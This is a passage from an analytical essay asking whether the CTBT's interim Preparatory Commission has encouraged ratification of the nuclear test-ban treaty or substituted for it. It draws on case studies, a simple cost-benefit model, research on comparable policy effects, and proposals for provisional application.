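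The order of events suggests that the Commission helped with a decision the government had already taken. Indonesia had all six of its stations by 2007, when it was still waiting for the nuclear powers. Two of its legislators travelled to Vienna for briefings in June 2010, two months after Natalegawa's announcement. CTBTO said at the time that the visit was meant to smooth the vote in parliament, and it may well have done so. All nine parties supported ratification.

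Many people hoped that Indonesia's ratification would lead other states to ratify. Natalegawa wanted to "create momentum to encourage others who are still holding out", and the Indonesian news agency Antara, in *RI leads drive for nuke free world*, wrote of an expected domino effect among the eight remaining required states. But Ismet Ahmad, an Indonesian lawmaker, said the vote had "no significance" unless nuclear states also ratified, according to the Arms Control Association's *Indonesia Ratifies Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. No other required state has ratified since.

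Some of Indonesia's neighbours did follow. Brunei, Myanmar, Thailand, Papua New Guinea and Timor-Leste had not ratified in 2011, and all five now have. China and North Korea, both on the list of 44, are the only countries in South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East that have not ratified.

Zimbabwe signed in 1999 and ratified in February 2019. It hosts a seismic station, and its foreign ministry praised the Commission's "valuable services in disaster warning". But President Emmerson Mnangagwa attributed the ratification to "a new dispensation in the country", according to The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper. The foreign minister added that staying outside the treaty did nothing for disarmament. Neither hosting the station nor belonging to the Commission had led the previous government to ratify.

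Tonga signed and ratified the treaty on the same day, 7 July 2026. Its ambassador to the UN, Viliami Vaʻinga Tōnē, spoke of the harm that nuclear tests had done to the Pacific. CTBTO attributes the ratification to years of contact between Tongan leaders, neighbouring countries and the secretariat. Robert Floyd visited Tonga in May 2025, met its prime minister that September, and met the ambassador in April 2026, shortly before the government confirmed its decision.

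All this attention probably affected when Tonga acted, because it could have signed at any time in the previous 30 years. But ratifying required Tonga to change very little. It has no nuclear weapons, and the 1985 Treaty of Rarotonga, which makes the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone, already forbade it to allow tests on its territory. Matangi Tonga's *Tonga signs three key UN treaties on nuclear disarmament and ocean conservation* (2026) reported that on the same day Tonga also joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and ratified an agreement on protecting marine life in international waters. The prohibition treaty has no global monitoring network, so Tonga evidently did not need one before joining a nuclear treaty.

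The momentum argument therefore holds best for states like Tonga, where the main obstacle is a small government busy with other work. Many of these states would probably have ratified eventually, and outreach led them to do it sooner. But that outreach didn't require shared investment, since a small office with a travel budget could have visited Tonga and helped with the legal paperwork without running 300 monitoring facilities. The facilities may still have made officials more willing to listen, by making the treaty seem more likely to take effect.

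### Holdouts waiting for one another

Several of the remaining holdouts seem to have tied their decisions to those of other countries, as China has to the United States and Pakistan to India. The Arms Control Association thinks that China's inaction has made it easier for India not to reconsider. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told the UN in 1998 that India would not be among the last states blocking the treaty. North Korean officials have linked the treaty to what they call the United States' hostile policy.

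These conditions depend on what a rival does, so investment in Vienna cannot satisfy them. If the states that set them are sincere, American ratification would do more for the treaty than any number of ratifications by states outside the list. McGrath reached the same conclusion in 2008, but added that some holdouts might stay out even if the United States ratified.

Promises to ratify after the United States does may not be sincere. China gives up nothing by making such a promise while the Senate refuses to approve the treaty, and only an American ratification would test it. Indonesia dropped the same condition when it suited its government, but Indonesia had no nuclear arsenal and was giving up no military option, so it is a poor guide to what China or India would do.

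The Commission in Vienna has given the United States the same kind of attention it gave Indonesia. In 2011 the Obama administration was briefing senators on the technical questions that had troubled the Senate in 1999, and several members of Congress toured the Commission's headquarters. The administration never put the treaty to a vote. Supporters did not have the votes in the Senate, whereas every party in Indonesia favoured ratification.

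### Russia withdraws its ratification

Russia had more invested in the treaty than most states. It ratified in 2000, had an agreement with the Commission covering the stations on its territory, and worked in the Commission for more than two decades. In October 2019 it was still welcoming new members and calling each ratification "vital for the Treaty" (Russian Embassy in Botswana, *Press-release on the process of entry into force*, 2019), but four years later it withdrew its own ratification.

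Russian officials justified withdrawing ratification by citing the United States' failure to ratify, not the Commission's performance. President Putin spoke of a "tit-for-tat response" to the United States. CTR Center's *Russia withdraws from the nuclear test ban treaty* (2023) quotes Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the lower house, as saying, "We have been waiting for 23 years for Washington to ratify." According to TASS's *CTBT deratification puts Russia on par with US* (2023), Mikhail Ulyanov, the Russian envoy in Vienna, wrote that the new law put Russia "on an equal footing" with the United States. These public justifications may leave out other motives, but RSIS (2024), a Singaporean research institute, also interprets the decision as an attempt to restore parity.

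The withdrawal took effect on 3 November 2023. The same day, the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia would continue to participate in the Commission and observe its testing moratorium, according to Interfax's *Russia notifies UN of CTBT ratification withdrawal*.

Russia's investment may help explain why it stayed in the Commission. It gave Russia no reason to keep its ratification, because Russia could revoke that without losing its vote, its access to the data or its nationals' posts in the secretariat. It is uncertain whether Russia would have kept its ratification if those rights had depended on it, since the officials' complaint was about the United States, which had enjoyed the same rights since 1996 without ratifying.

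## Does an interim body remove the pressure to ratify?

Russia lost nothing at the Commission in Vienna by withdrawing its ratification, nor have the United States and China by never ratifying. Critics of interim bodies argue that holdouts already receive much of what the treaty offers, so the remaining benefits don't outweigh the disadvantages of ratifying. They also argue that the treaty's supporters press less hard for ratification because they see a system that already works. If the critics are right, the Commission has substituted for a binding ban.

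The fact that states can benefit from an interim body without ratifying does not alone prove that the body substitutes for the treaty. The benefit has to matter to a government that might otherwise have ratified, and many holdouts refused for reasons unrelated to the interim body in Vienna.

### What a signatory gets without ratifying

The United States benefits greatly from the Commission without having ratified the treaty. Rebecca Johnson noted in UNIDIR's journal in 2006 that the country held posts in Vienna and received the network's data. In return, it was responsible for about a fifth of the Commission's costs. It also votes, as any signatory can.

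The United States has funded the Commission's work selectively. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided to pay all but a small part of the American share of the Commission's budget. According to Nancy Gallagher, in the same issue of UNIDIR's journal, the reasoning was that the network helped to deter and detect foreign tests, but preparing for on-site inspections was pointless for a country that did not intend to ratify. From 2002 the United States withheld funding for inspection work. For 2006 the administration requested only $14.4 million, about 75% of the American share, and Congress approved it. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice attributed the shortfall to tight budgets rather than opposition to the Commission's work.

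US support for monitoring continued under President Obama, who wanted to ratify the test-ban treaty. His administration requested $33.0 million for the monitoring system for 2012 and another $7.5 million for projects to improve verification, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty: Background and Current Developments*, a report for the US Congress (Medalia, 2011).

Bush paid only for what the United States could get as a signatory, not for what required ratification, as we would expect if the substitution argument were right. But this does not show that he refused to ratify because the data was available without ratification. He opposed the treaty on other grounds, and losing the data would probably not have changed his mind.

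Because the network succeeded, American supporters of the treaty could no longer present the network as a benefit the country would miss by staying out. This probably mattered little, since the treaty had fallen far short in the Senate in 1999 even when supporters could make that argument.

Carlson also quotes a 2016 resolution in which the UN Security Council recognized that the system's monitoring and analysis contribute to regional stability "even absent entry into force of the Treaty". The Council meant to support the treaty, and the same resolution urged the holdouts to join, but a holdout could take the statement as confirmation that the useful part of the treaty already exists.

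### Data that holdouts keep back

The benefit available without ratifying is smaller than the number of certified stations suggests, because some states have not shared data from their territory. In *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, a law article on ways around the 44-state rule, Koplow (2017) lists China, Egypt, India, Iran and Pakistan as having been slow to set up their planned stations or unwilling to send data from them before entry into force. Iran stopped transmitting in 2007. China held back for years and had only recently begun to cooperate more when Koplow wrote. According to Carlson, India, which is not a member, withdrew the facilities planned for its territory.

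These gaps matter because several of the countries are among those that other governments most want to monitor. Without readings from inside a country, analysts must rely on stations across the border, which may miss small events. Other governments could therefore still gain from entry into force, even in monitoring, which seems the most complete part of the treaty.

Under this arrangement, China and Iran could receive readings from everyone else while limiting their own, and could keep their cooperation to offer later. Entry into force would remove this advantage, which gives them a small extra reason not to ratify. But neither government has given that reason, and China's recent cooperation suggests that it did not value the advantage highly.

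### What ratification would still add

Entry into force would give a holdout the right to request inspections, a council that can take up suspected violations, and a legal ban on testing by its rivals. It would also bind the holdout, and governments disagree about whether the benefits are worth that.

A 2009 article in the Foreign Service Journal, a magazine for American diplomats, made the supporters' case that ratification was essential for short-notice inspections and for keeping other countries' long-term political and financial support for the monitoring network. It also argued that monitoring had become so effective that no cheat could be confident of hiding an explosion large enough to threaten American security. Supporters need this claim to answer doubts about verification, but a reluctant senator could conclude from it that the country is already protected.

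Opponents see little left to gain from ratification. According to SLDinfo's *CTBT Verification Issues*, they point out that the Security Council can respond to a nuclear test directly, as it did after North Korea's in October 2006. They argue that the treaty organization's deliberations might delay the Council. Bailey and Scheber concluded in 2011 that American ratification would bring "few if any tangible benefits" and significant new risks.

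The Bush administration objected to the ban itself. Medalia records that in January 2002 a senior Pentagon official, J.D. Crouch, said the government would keep its moratorium on testing and continue to oppose the treaty. Meanwhile, the Energy Department was planning to shorten the time it needed to prepare a test, which was then 24 to 36 months. In 2007 Rice wrote that the administration could give no guarantees about the moratorium, because a fault in a warhead might require a test. In a statement on that year's defence bill, the White House argued against ratification because it would be imprudent to "tie the hands of a future administration".

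A government that thinks this way refuses to ratify mainly because of the treaty's central obligation, the ban on testing. It would have wanted to remain free to test even if the Commission had never sent it any data.

### Ghose's case for moratoria

Arundhati Ghose, the ambassador who rejected the treaty on India's behalf in 1996, argued in UNIDIR's journal ten years later that the world already had a test ban in practice. Ghose noted that all the states with nuclear weapons, or able to make them, had announced voluntary moratoria. India had declared its own after its 1998 tests, and the government told parliament that doing so had met the treaty's "basic obligation".

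Ghose compared a moratorium with the treaty. Both stop nuclear explosions. The treaty is supposed to be permanent, but a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and Ghose thought a government was unlikely to end a moratorium for a lesser reason. In either case, the Security Council would probably step in after a test. Ghose also expected states to comply more readily with a promise they had made freely than with one imposed on them.

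Verification was the hardest point for this argument. Ghose conceded that a moratorium could not provide the assurance of a verification system, and called such a system absolutely necessary. But Ghose argued that many governments would end a moratorium openly, and that modern technology would probably expose those that tested in secret. Ghose also admitted that moratoria do not bring nuclear disarmament closer, but considered the treaty no better.

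Gallagher replied that governments had never agreed on what the moratoria cover, so a nuclear power could quietly exempt very small tests. Secret testing would also be easier without the treaty in force. Countries without nuclear weapons also care about the legal commitment itself, because the nuclear powers promised in 1995 to negotiate a test-ban treaty to secure the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

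Carlson quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who gave a different reply in 2018. He said North Korea's tests had shown that "no ad hoc measure can replace a global, legally binding ban". The example is weaker than it sounds because North Korea had not joined the test-ban treaty, and a government determined to test could have kept refusing to join. The tests do show that restraint by most states does not bind the rest.

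According to Koplow, Russia's UN ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Security Council in 2016 that moratoria on nuclear testing could not fully replace binding rules. In 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and kept only its moratorium.

The threats of 2025 exposed the main weakness in Ghose's argument, which is that a president can end a moratorium with an announcement. A state leaving the treaty would first have to give six months' notice and state its reasons. This would not stop a determined government, but it would give other countries time to respond.

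Ghose's view of how governments would treat India was better supported. When the United States agreed to supply India with nuclear technology in 2006, it did not require India to join the test ban. Johnson criticized the deal for this and noted that the treaty was not even mentioned. The United States evidently accepted India's moratorium as sufficient and gave up an opportunity to ask for more.

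India's moratorium had substituted for the treaty, and the Commission had little to do with it. India was not a member and did not need to be one to stop testing. At most, the Commission helped indirectly, because its network makes it easier to believe that other countries are keeping their moratoria.

### Do supporters press less hard?

Gallagher thought moratoria had also made the treaty's supporters complacent. Many in the United States had been "more passive than passionate" because they believed the norm against testing already provided the main security benefits without the drawbacks and risks of ratification. In an April 2004 poll that Gallagher cites, 56% of respondents believed the United States already took part in the treaty, while 36% knew it did not. Well over 80% wanted it to take part.

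People who think their country has joined a treaty have no reason to lobby for it. Gallagher blamed the moratorium for this mistaken belief, but the poll cannot confirm that. Many voters know little about treaties, and a similar share might have been wrong even if the United States had still been testing. The Commission is an even less likely cause, because most voters have probably never heard of it.

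The Commission may have had a more direct effect on people who knew it well. By 2006 some supporters wanted the ratifying states to apply the treaty provisionally among themselves. Johnson reports that officials in Vienna feared the Bush administration would retaliate by cutting off all American funding. Supporters in Washington advised against reminding Republicans of a treaty they seemed to have forgotten.

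The interim body gave supporters something to lose, and some became more cautious to protect it. Johnson thought they were too cautious, because the United States would lose more in intelligence and influence than the other members would lose in money. But the danger was real. Koplow notes that in 2017 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to restrict the Commission's American funding. The evidence of caution concerns only one proposal, however, and the Obama administration later spoke openly for ratification while continuing to pay for the network.

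Some opponents of the same proposal worried about substitution. Mackby (2011), in *Nonproliferation Verification and the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, reported that some experts feared provisional application would provide "a screen behind which nonparties could hide" and delay entry into force indefinitely. Gallagher had already described how this could happen. Russia had ratified by 2006 and the United States had not, so under provisional application Russia might have to accept an inspection at its test site while the United States was exempt, which would give Washington a new reason to stay out of the treaty.

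These warnings were about provisional application, not the Commission, which does not impose a test ban. Gallagher wanted the Commission to keep preparing the network, and argued that withholding full verification powers until the treaty entered into force gave governments a reason to work for ratification. Mackby's report is therefore not evidence that the Commission has delayed the treaty.

An incomplete arrangement can also give campaigners a way to press for a complete one. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and by 1984 the campaign for a full ban was weak. Aaron Tovish, who worked on the effort that followed, writes in UNIDIR's journal that Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of national legislators, noticed that the treaty was unusually easy to amend. In August 1988 five states formally proposed turning it into a comprehensive ban. By the following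 May, 41 parties had asked for a conference to consider the proposal, two more than the rules required.

The conference met in January 1991. It could not adopt the amendment, because the United States and Britain each had a veto, but it voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to keep the process open. In September 1992 the US Congress cut off money for nuclear testing, and negotiations on the present treaty followed. Tovish credits combined pressure from campaigners, legislators and other governments, though the end of the Cold War must have helped.

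The 1963 treaty may have reduced the pressure for a full ban for many years, since no one formally proposed the amendment until the treaty had been in place for 25 years. But it also gave ordinary members the right to force a debate that the nuclear powers did not want. The Commission's members have no comparable way to force the issue, because the conferences on entry into force cannot change the 44-state rule.

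### A worked example

A small model shows when a benefit available without ratifying would change a government's decision. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a treaty's benefits are worth 10 to a state, and the loss of military freedom and the political effort needed at home to ratify it together offset 8 of that. Without an interim body, the state gains 2 by ratifying, so it ratifies.

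Now suppose an interim body gives every signatory 40% of the treaty's benefit, or 4, whether or not it ratifies. Ratifying adds only the remaining 6 and still costs 8. The state would end up with 2 if it ratified and 4 if it did not, so it does not ratify, and the interim body has become a substitute for the treaty.

But the body may also make ratification easier, for example by training experts or settling technical doubts that legislators would otherwise fight over. The table shows what happens if this lowers the cost of ratifying to 7, 5 or 3. It also includes a holdout with a ratification cost of 30. The gain from ratifying is the benefit that ratification adds, minus its cost.

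| Cost without the body | Cost with the body | Gain from ratifying without the body | Gain from ratifying with the body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 2 | −2 | The body stops the state from ratifying |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | −1 | The body stops the state from ratifying |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | The state ratifies, but has less reason to |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 | The state ratifies, and has more reason to |
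| 30 | 30 | −20 | −24 | The state stays out either way |

The general condition is simple. Let B be the treaty's full benefit, F the part that the body gives away, C the cost of ratifying without the body, and c the cost with it. The state gains B − C by ratifying if there is no body, and B − F − c if there is one. The body strengthens the case for ratifying when

B − F − c > B − C, which simplifies to C − c > F.

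To strengthen a state's reasons to ratify, the body must therefore reduce the burden of ratifying by more than the benefit it provides without ratification. In the example, the reduction must be more than 4. Lowering the burden from 8 to 5 is not enough, although the state still ratifies because the remaining benefit of ratifying exceeds the burden.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee ratification. The holdout with a cost of 30 would ratify only if the body reduced its cost to below 6. Removing the free benefit would not make it ratify either, because it would still lose 20 by doing so.

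The 44-state rule makes the free benefit matter less. One ratification does not bring the CTBT into force, so a government has to consider how likely the others are to follow. If it puts the chance at one in ten, its expected benefit from ratifying is 1 without the body and 0.6 with it. Both are far below the burden of 8, which it would bear in full on ratifying, and the body lowers the expected benefit by only 0.4.

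The model may also understate the body's contribution by assuming that the treaty would be worth 10 without it. The CTBT requires a verification system that is ready when the treaty enters into force, so somebody has to build it beforehand. Suppose the treaty would be worth only 7 without that preparation. A state facing a cost of 8 would then have stayed out even if the body had never existed. The body would strengthen that state's reasons to ratify if it cut the cost by more than 1, and the state would ratify if the cut were more than 2.

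The United States probably resembles the holdout for which ratifying has large drawbacks, at least when the treaty's opponents are in power or hold enough Senate seats to block it. The network has done little to address their main objections, so it has probably not reduced those drawbacks by much. It has also provided a valuable benefit without requiring ratification. The Commission may therefore have slightly weakened the American case for ratifying without changing the outcome. This effect would matter more if the Senate were ever within a few votes of approval.

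### Evidence from other fields

Researchers have found similar effects where a modest measure competes with a stricter one. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials on companies' voluntary programmes to limit environmental harm. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

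This matters for interim bodies because the activists and officials were interested in the subject and had reasons to want strict rules, yet the voluntary measures still reduced their demand for such rules. The finding about full participation is also a problem for the Commission, because nearly every state has joined it.

But companies may limit themselves in order to avoid regulation. In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra writes that firms try to signal that they are solving a problem themselves and that stricter rules are unnecessary. The signatories, however, set up the Commission to prepare for a binding treaty, and most have since ratified it. The comparison better fits a holdout that points to its membership or its moratorium when others ask it to ratify.

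*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper, models the contest between activists, companies and a regulator over time. In the model, the possibility that companies will regulate themselves saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Similarly, governments could get some cooperation at low cost but take longer to reach a binding treaty. But nobody can impose the test-ban treaty on China or the United States the way a regulator can impose rules on a company, so holdouts have less need to pre-empt it by cooperating voluntarily.

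Six experiments on climate policy, with about 4,400 participants in total, measured how offering a cheap policy affects public support for a costly one, a carbon tax. The cheap policy was a "nudge", a rule that enrols households in a renewable electricity plan by default. In the first experiment, with 201 participants, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option, compared with 55% when they could also choose the nudge.

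A repeat with 800 participants found smaller drops. Support fell from 72% to 63% under the original description of the tax, and from 46% to 38% when the description stressed its effect on household costs. Both drops were in the expected direction but just short of statistical significance.

The next experiment tested whether people simply disliked adopting two policies at once. With the tax again described as painful, support for it fell from 45% to 26% when participants could also choose the green nudge, but was 44% when the other option was a nudge about retirement savings. A nudge therefore reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem.

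The effect also appeared among people with policy experience. In a sample of 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy, support for the carbon tax was 76% when they were asked about the tax first and 59% when they were asked about the nudge first. In a similar comparison, asking about a retirement nudge first lowered support for a larger social security programme from 64% to 54%, though the statistical evidence for this drop was weaker.

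In the last experiment, telling participants how little the nudge would reduce emissions reversed the effect. Support for the tax was 72% among those who were told this, compared with 60% among those who only considered the nudge. Their support for the nudge stayed about the same. This suggests that an interim body could limit substitution by being frank about what it cannot do.

The test-ban record is less encouraging about that remedy. The dispute over the alleged Chinese test made the network's limits public without changing the American position on the treaty. The experiments are a better guide to how voters and campaigners might react than to how a nuclear power decides, because participants can change their minds without consequence, while a government has to consider its weapons programme, its rivals and its legislature.

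Research on peacekeeping is closer to how governments behave. In *The Peacekeeping-Peacemaking Dilemma*, Greig and Diehl (2005) asked whether peacekeeping forces help the two sides in a conflict reach a settlement. According to the Illinois News Bureau, their later analysis of civil wars and wars between states found that the two sides were much less likely to negotiate directly or accept mediation when peacekeepers were present.

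Greig and Diehl's explanation, in *Peacekeeping*, is that when peacekeepers stop the fighting, they may also remove a reason for the two sides to make the concessions that a full settlement requires. The comparison is imperfect because peacekeepers may go to conflicts that were already unusually hard to settle, which would partly explain why there were fewer negotiations.

For nuclear testing, the moratoria are more like a ceasefire than the Commission is. They stopped the explosions that had made a treaty seem urgent, and most of the nuclear powers had begun their moratoria before the Commission existed. The Commission's network makes it easier to see whether the moratoria are holding, much as observers monitor a ceasefire. The network may help prolong a situation that governments find tolerable, but closing it would not make them negotiate or ratify unless they also feared that testing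 would resume.

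## Does interim status become permanent?

Governments had expected to need the Commission for only a few years, but it turned 30 in November 2026. An arrangement meant to be temporary becomes entrenched when it turns into a lasting one and people come to accept it as such. An entrenched Commission would look much like one that had substituted for the treaty, because in both cases there would be a busy organization in Vienna and no binding ban.

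The causes may be quite different, though. If nine states refuse to ratify because of their rivals or their weapons programmes, the Commission has not delayed the treaty's entry into force, and closing it would not lead them to ratify.

An interim body's entrenchment delays the treaty only if it changes what governments do. Supporters might stop asking for ratification because the interim arrangement now seems normal. Or a holdout might answer requests to ratify by pointing out that it already belongs to a permanent organization.

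### How settled the arrangement has become

Koplow wrote in 2017 that the Commission and its secretariat had become nearly full-fledged international institutions that host high-level conferences and conclude legally binding agreements.

Diplomatic habit has also blurred the difference between signing and ratifying. At the 2003 conference on the test ban's entry into force, South Africa and other ratifying states wanted the final declaration to mention the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel, which has not joined that treaty and had only signed the test ban, objected, and the mention was left out. *Beyond Article XIV* (Johnson 2003) notes that the conference's rules reserved decisions for ratifying states. By letting a signatory block consensus, the ratifying states gave away one of the few privileges they could have offered in return for ratification.

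Some supporters now speak as if the treaty were already working. In IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a member of an international doctors' movement against nuclear war said in September 2026 that the treaty was "still functioning" because all signatories comply with it. Seven months earlier, the United States had accused two signatories, China and Russia, of testing. Koplow described a stronger version of this view, that a "virtual" test ban already exists and is almost sufficient for global security. Koplow rejected it because, without a treaty in force, the ban is not permanent and nobody can demand an inspection.

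A related argument is that the verification system should be judged separately from the treaty, by scientific measures such as the number of working stations and the quality of the analysis, because ratification depends on the security situation, which scientists cannot change. By those measures, the Commission has nearly done its job. This is a fair way to assess the engineers in Vienna, but it leaves out on-site inspection, and a government that adopted it as policy could count the test ban as a success indefinitely without obtaining another ratification.

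Most governments have not gone that far. The Commission has lasted, but most of its members still call it unfinished. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported in August that the European Union wanted the missing states to ratify "without any preconditions or further delay". The UN's yearly resolution in support of the treaty still gets well over 150 votes.

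### The proposal to drop "preparatory" and "provisional"

In September 2011, on the treaty's fifteenth anniversary, Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Washington think tank the Stimson Center, proposed making the Commission permanent in name. He set out the idea in *Securing Valuable Global Services* (2011), an article on the blog Arms Control Wonk. A Security Council resolution or a collective decision of the signatories would drop "Preparatory" from the Commission's name and "Provisional" from that of its Technical Secretariat. Krepon wanted the words removed from letterheads and from the international "lexicon", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Experts Propose Making CTBTO Institutions Permanent*.

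Krepon feared that the monitoring system would deteriorate while the treaty was not in force. A permanent title, he argued, would show that governments were still committed and encourage them to complete, maintain and upgrade the stations. The system was worth protecting because it detected nuclear tests, provided tsunami warnings and tracked radiation from reactor accidents. Even the United States, which had a world-class monitoring system of its own, needed the Commission's data because some governments do not trust American claims about other countries' nuclear activities.

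The obvious objection is that the change would be only symbolic and would concede that the treaty might never enter into force. Krepon agreed that the change was a poor substitute for entry into force, but replied that its critics could not persuade enough Republican senators, or countries such as Egypt, India and North Korea, to support the treaty. France and China had taken 22 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the test ban's holdouts would probably take longer.

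That comparison is of limited use because the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force since 1970, so France and China were joining a treaty that was already binding. The test ban's holdouts are outside a treaty that does not bind anyone yet, and renaming its interim body would not bring it into force.

*Language Matters* (2011), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's account of the discussion at Stimson, goes further than Krepon did. It argues that new names could "further entrench" the institutions' work as something governments take for granted, and so strengthen the case for entry into force. It does not explain why a government that takes the monitoring for granted would feel more need to ratify. Such a government seems at least as likely to feel less need, especially if it already receives the data.

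The argument about money also contains a tension. The biggest concern in the same account is that some countries would stop paying unless they believed the treaty would one day enter into force. If that belief keeps them paying, a name change that suggests the treaty will never enter into force could reduce funding.

The signatories never made the change, so its effect can't be known. Koplow presented four legal options at the 2011 meeting, where renaming was the favourite. By 2017, however, Koplow had concluded that renaming would not hasten the treaty's entry into force. The proposal would not have given any state new obligations, and it would probably have had little effect on whether the holdouts joined.

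### Security Council resolution 2310

The UN Security Council came close to giving the network the recognition Krepon wanted. In Resolution 2310, adopted in September 2016, it stated that the monitoring contributes to stability even without entry into force. It also encouraged countries with stations to send their data to Vienna on a testing and provisional basis, and called upon all states to refrain from nuclear tests. Carlson notes that lawyers generally read "calls upon" as an appeal rather than an order, so the resolution did not create a legal ban.

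Opponents in Washington nevertheless accused the Obama administration of using the Council to get around the Senate, and their worry had some legal basis. Koplow writes that the Council endorsed a statement the five nuclear powers had made days earlier, which said that a test would defeat the treaty's purpose. Signatories have a duty under the Vienna Convention not to defeat a treaty's purpose, so the endorsement might bind the United States not to test, even though the Senate had rejected the treaty. At a Senate hearing that month, a former senior official said that the Senate had never approved the Vienna Convention partly because binding the country before ratification would be "a diminution of the role and the authority of the Senate".

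The dispute illustrates how strengthening a treaty before it is in force may make legislators less willing to consent to it, if they come to see their consent as unnecessary. In this case the effect was probably small, since supporters were already far short of 67 votes.

The resolution's effect on other holdouts is hard to detect. China began certifying its stations three months later, but station work takes years to plan, so the resolution is unlikely to have caused it. China joined in the monitoring while staying outside the treaty, as a holdout would if the interim arrangement were becoming entrenched, but it was also waiting for the United States.

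### What signatories owe before entry into force

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges states that have signed or ratified a treaty not to defeat its purpose before it enters into force. For states that have ratified, the duty applies "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed". India, Pakistan and North Korea have no such duty under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty because they have not signed it.

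The Vienna Convention does not define undue delay. Johnson thought in 2003, when the treaty was seven years old, that one could already argue the delay was undue. Carlson argued in 2019 that the passage of time is not enough, and that the delay must also be frustrating the treaty's purpose or have made the treaty less relevant. In applying this standard to the test ban, Carlson relies heavily on the Commission, whose members have built and paid for the network for decades and keep meeting to promote ratification. Carlson also notes that nearly all states have stopped testing. Carlson even suggests that taking part in the Commission creates obligations that limit a state's freedom to renounce the treaty.

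If Carlson is right, the more firmly an interim body is established, the harder it is for a ratifying state to claim that the delay has released it from its duty. A treaty that had waited 30 years with no organization working on it would be easier to abandon.

But the duty is a weak basis for a test ban. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention. It accepts many of the provisions as customary law, which binds states without a treaty, but has not specified which ones. No court or council has ruled on what the duty means for nuclear testing. And a signatory that has not ratified can end the duty by declaring that it will not join, without having to prove any delay in the treaty's entry into force. Russia gained this option in 2023, when it withdrew its ratification but kept its signature.

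### Johnson's plan for provisional application

Several experts have proposed ways to give the ban firmer legal force without waiting for the holdouts. Rebecca Johnson's plan was for the ratifying states to hold a conference of two or three days in 2004 and agree to apply the treaty provisionally. Johnson drafted an agreement with six clauses:

1. The participating states agree to apply provisions of the treaty before it enters into force.
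2. They apply all of it except Article XIV, which contains the 44-state rule. That rule stays in place, and efforts to satisfy it continue.
3. Every state that has ratified takes part automatically from a set date, unless it objects in writing.
4. A state that has only signed can take part by giving written notice.
5. All states keep paying their agreed contributions whether or not they take part, unless they give written notice of a change.
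6. The arrangement ends when the treaty enters into force. Before then a state can leave on the same grounds as the treaty itself allows, and it must state its reasons.

Under the third clause, governments don't need a second vote in their legislatures, and the fourth would let a government join when its legislature is deadlocked. An American president could in theory have used the fourth without Senate approval, which would surely have provoked a stronger version of the 2016 complaint.

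In 2003 the plan would have covered up to 105 states, including Britain, France and Russia. It could cover up to 179 today, but only two of them, Britain and France, have nuclear weapons. The participants would have a binding ban, an Executive Council and the right to request inspections on one another's territory. The fifth clause is meant to protect the Commission's income, but it lets any government reduce its payments by sending a letter.

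Johnson and Carlson disagree about who can decide to apply the treaty provisionally. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention requires the agreement of "the negotiating states". Johnson thought any group of ratifying states could decide among themselves. Carlson interpreted the phrase as covering all the states that took part in the General Assembly's adoption of the treaty, and suggested that they could agree through another Assembly resolution.

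Johnson expected the plan to increase the pressure on holdouts by making the ban more credible and any test more politically damaging. Johnson replied to the complaint that it would relieve the pressure on India, Pakistan and North Korea by saying that American opposition had already done so. Another fear was that the plan would postpone entry into force indefinitely. Johnson cited the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, which its members applied provisionally in part from July 1992 and which was fully in force by that November.

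The European case is a poor guide to the test ban. The governments wanted the treaty and needed to reassure their legislatures after the Warsaw Pact collapsed, so provisional application had to cover less than four months. Nobody had to win over a state that objected to the treaty's central obligation. Johnson's other example, the 1994 law of the sea agreement, is an even poorer guide because, by Koplow's chronology, the main convention already had enough ratifications to enter into force.

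Johnson also said that time was short. Many people in Washington expected President Bush to resume testing if re-elected in 2004, so Johnson argued that the treaty's supporters had little to lose. Bush won but did not resume testing, which made the argument from urgency much weaker. Johnson was still advocating provisional application in 2006.

### Koplow's second treaty

Koplow proposes a short additional treaty, called an implementing agreement, that would copy the whole test ban treaty except for the 44-state rule. It would not formally amend the original treaty, because the amendment procedure cannot be used until that treaty is in force.

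Under Koplow's draft, a state would choose how to join the new agreement: by signature alone, by a signature that takes effect after a year, or by signature followed by ratification. It would also choose when the test ban's terms should apply to it: immediately, after a year, or only once all 44 states have ratified the original treaty. Even for states that chose the immediate option, the terms would start to apply only a year after 20 states had accepted them. A state could change both choices later, and it would have to ratify the original treaty before or at the same time as it consented to the new one.

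This would let governments bargain in ways that the 44-state rule prevents. For example, the United States could agree to be bound once Russia and China were, without waiting for North Korea. If one of the missing Annex 2 states joined, its ratification would still count toward the original 44.

The Commission would become the full treaty organization for participants, with inspections and procedures for settling disputes, but would remain preparatory for everyone else. Koplow considers this split manageable but expects trouble over money, since only participants would have to pay for inspections.

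Koplow admits in a footnote that the plan would relieve some of the pressure on the holdout states, because campaigners could no longer accuse them of blocking the ban for the whole world. But that pressure had failed for two decades, and Koplow sees an advantage in easing it, since a state whose consent is no longer essential cannot demand large concessions in return.

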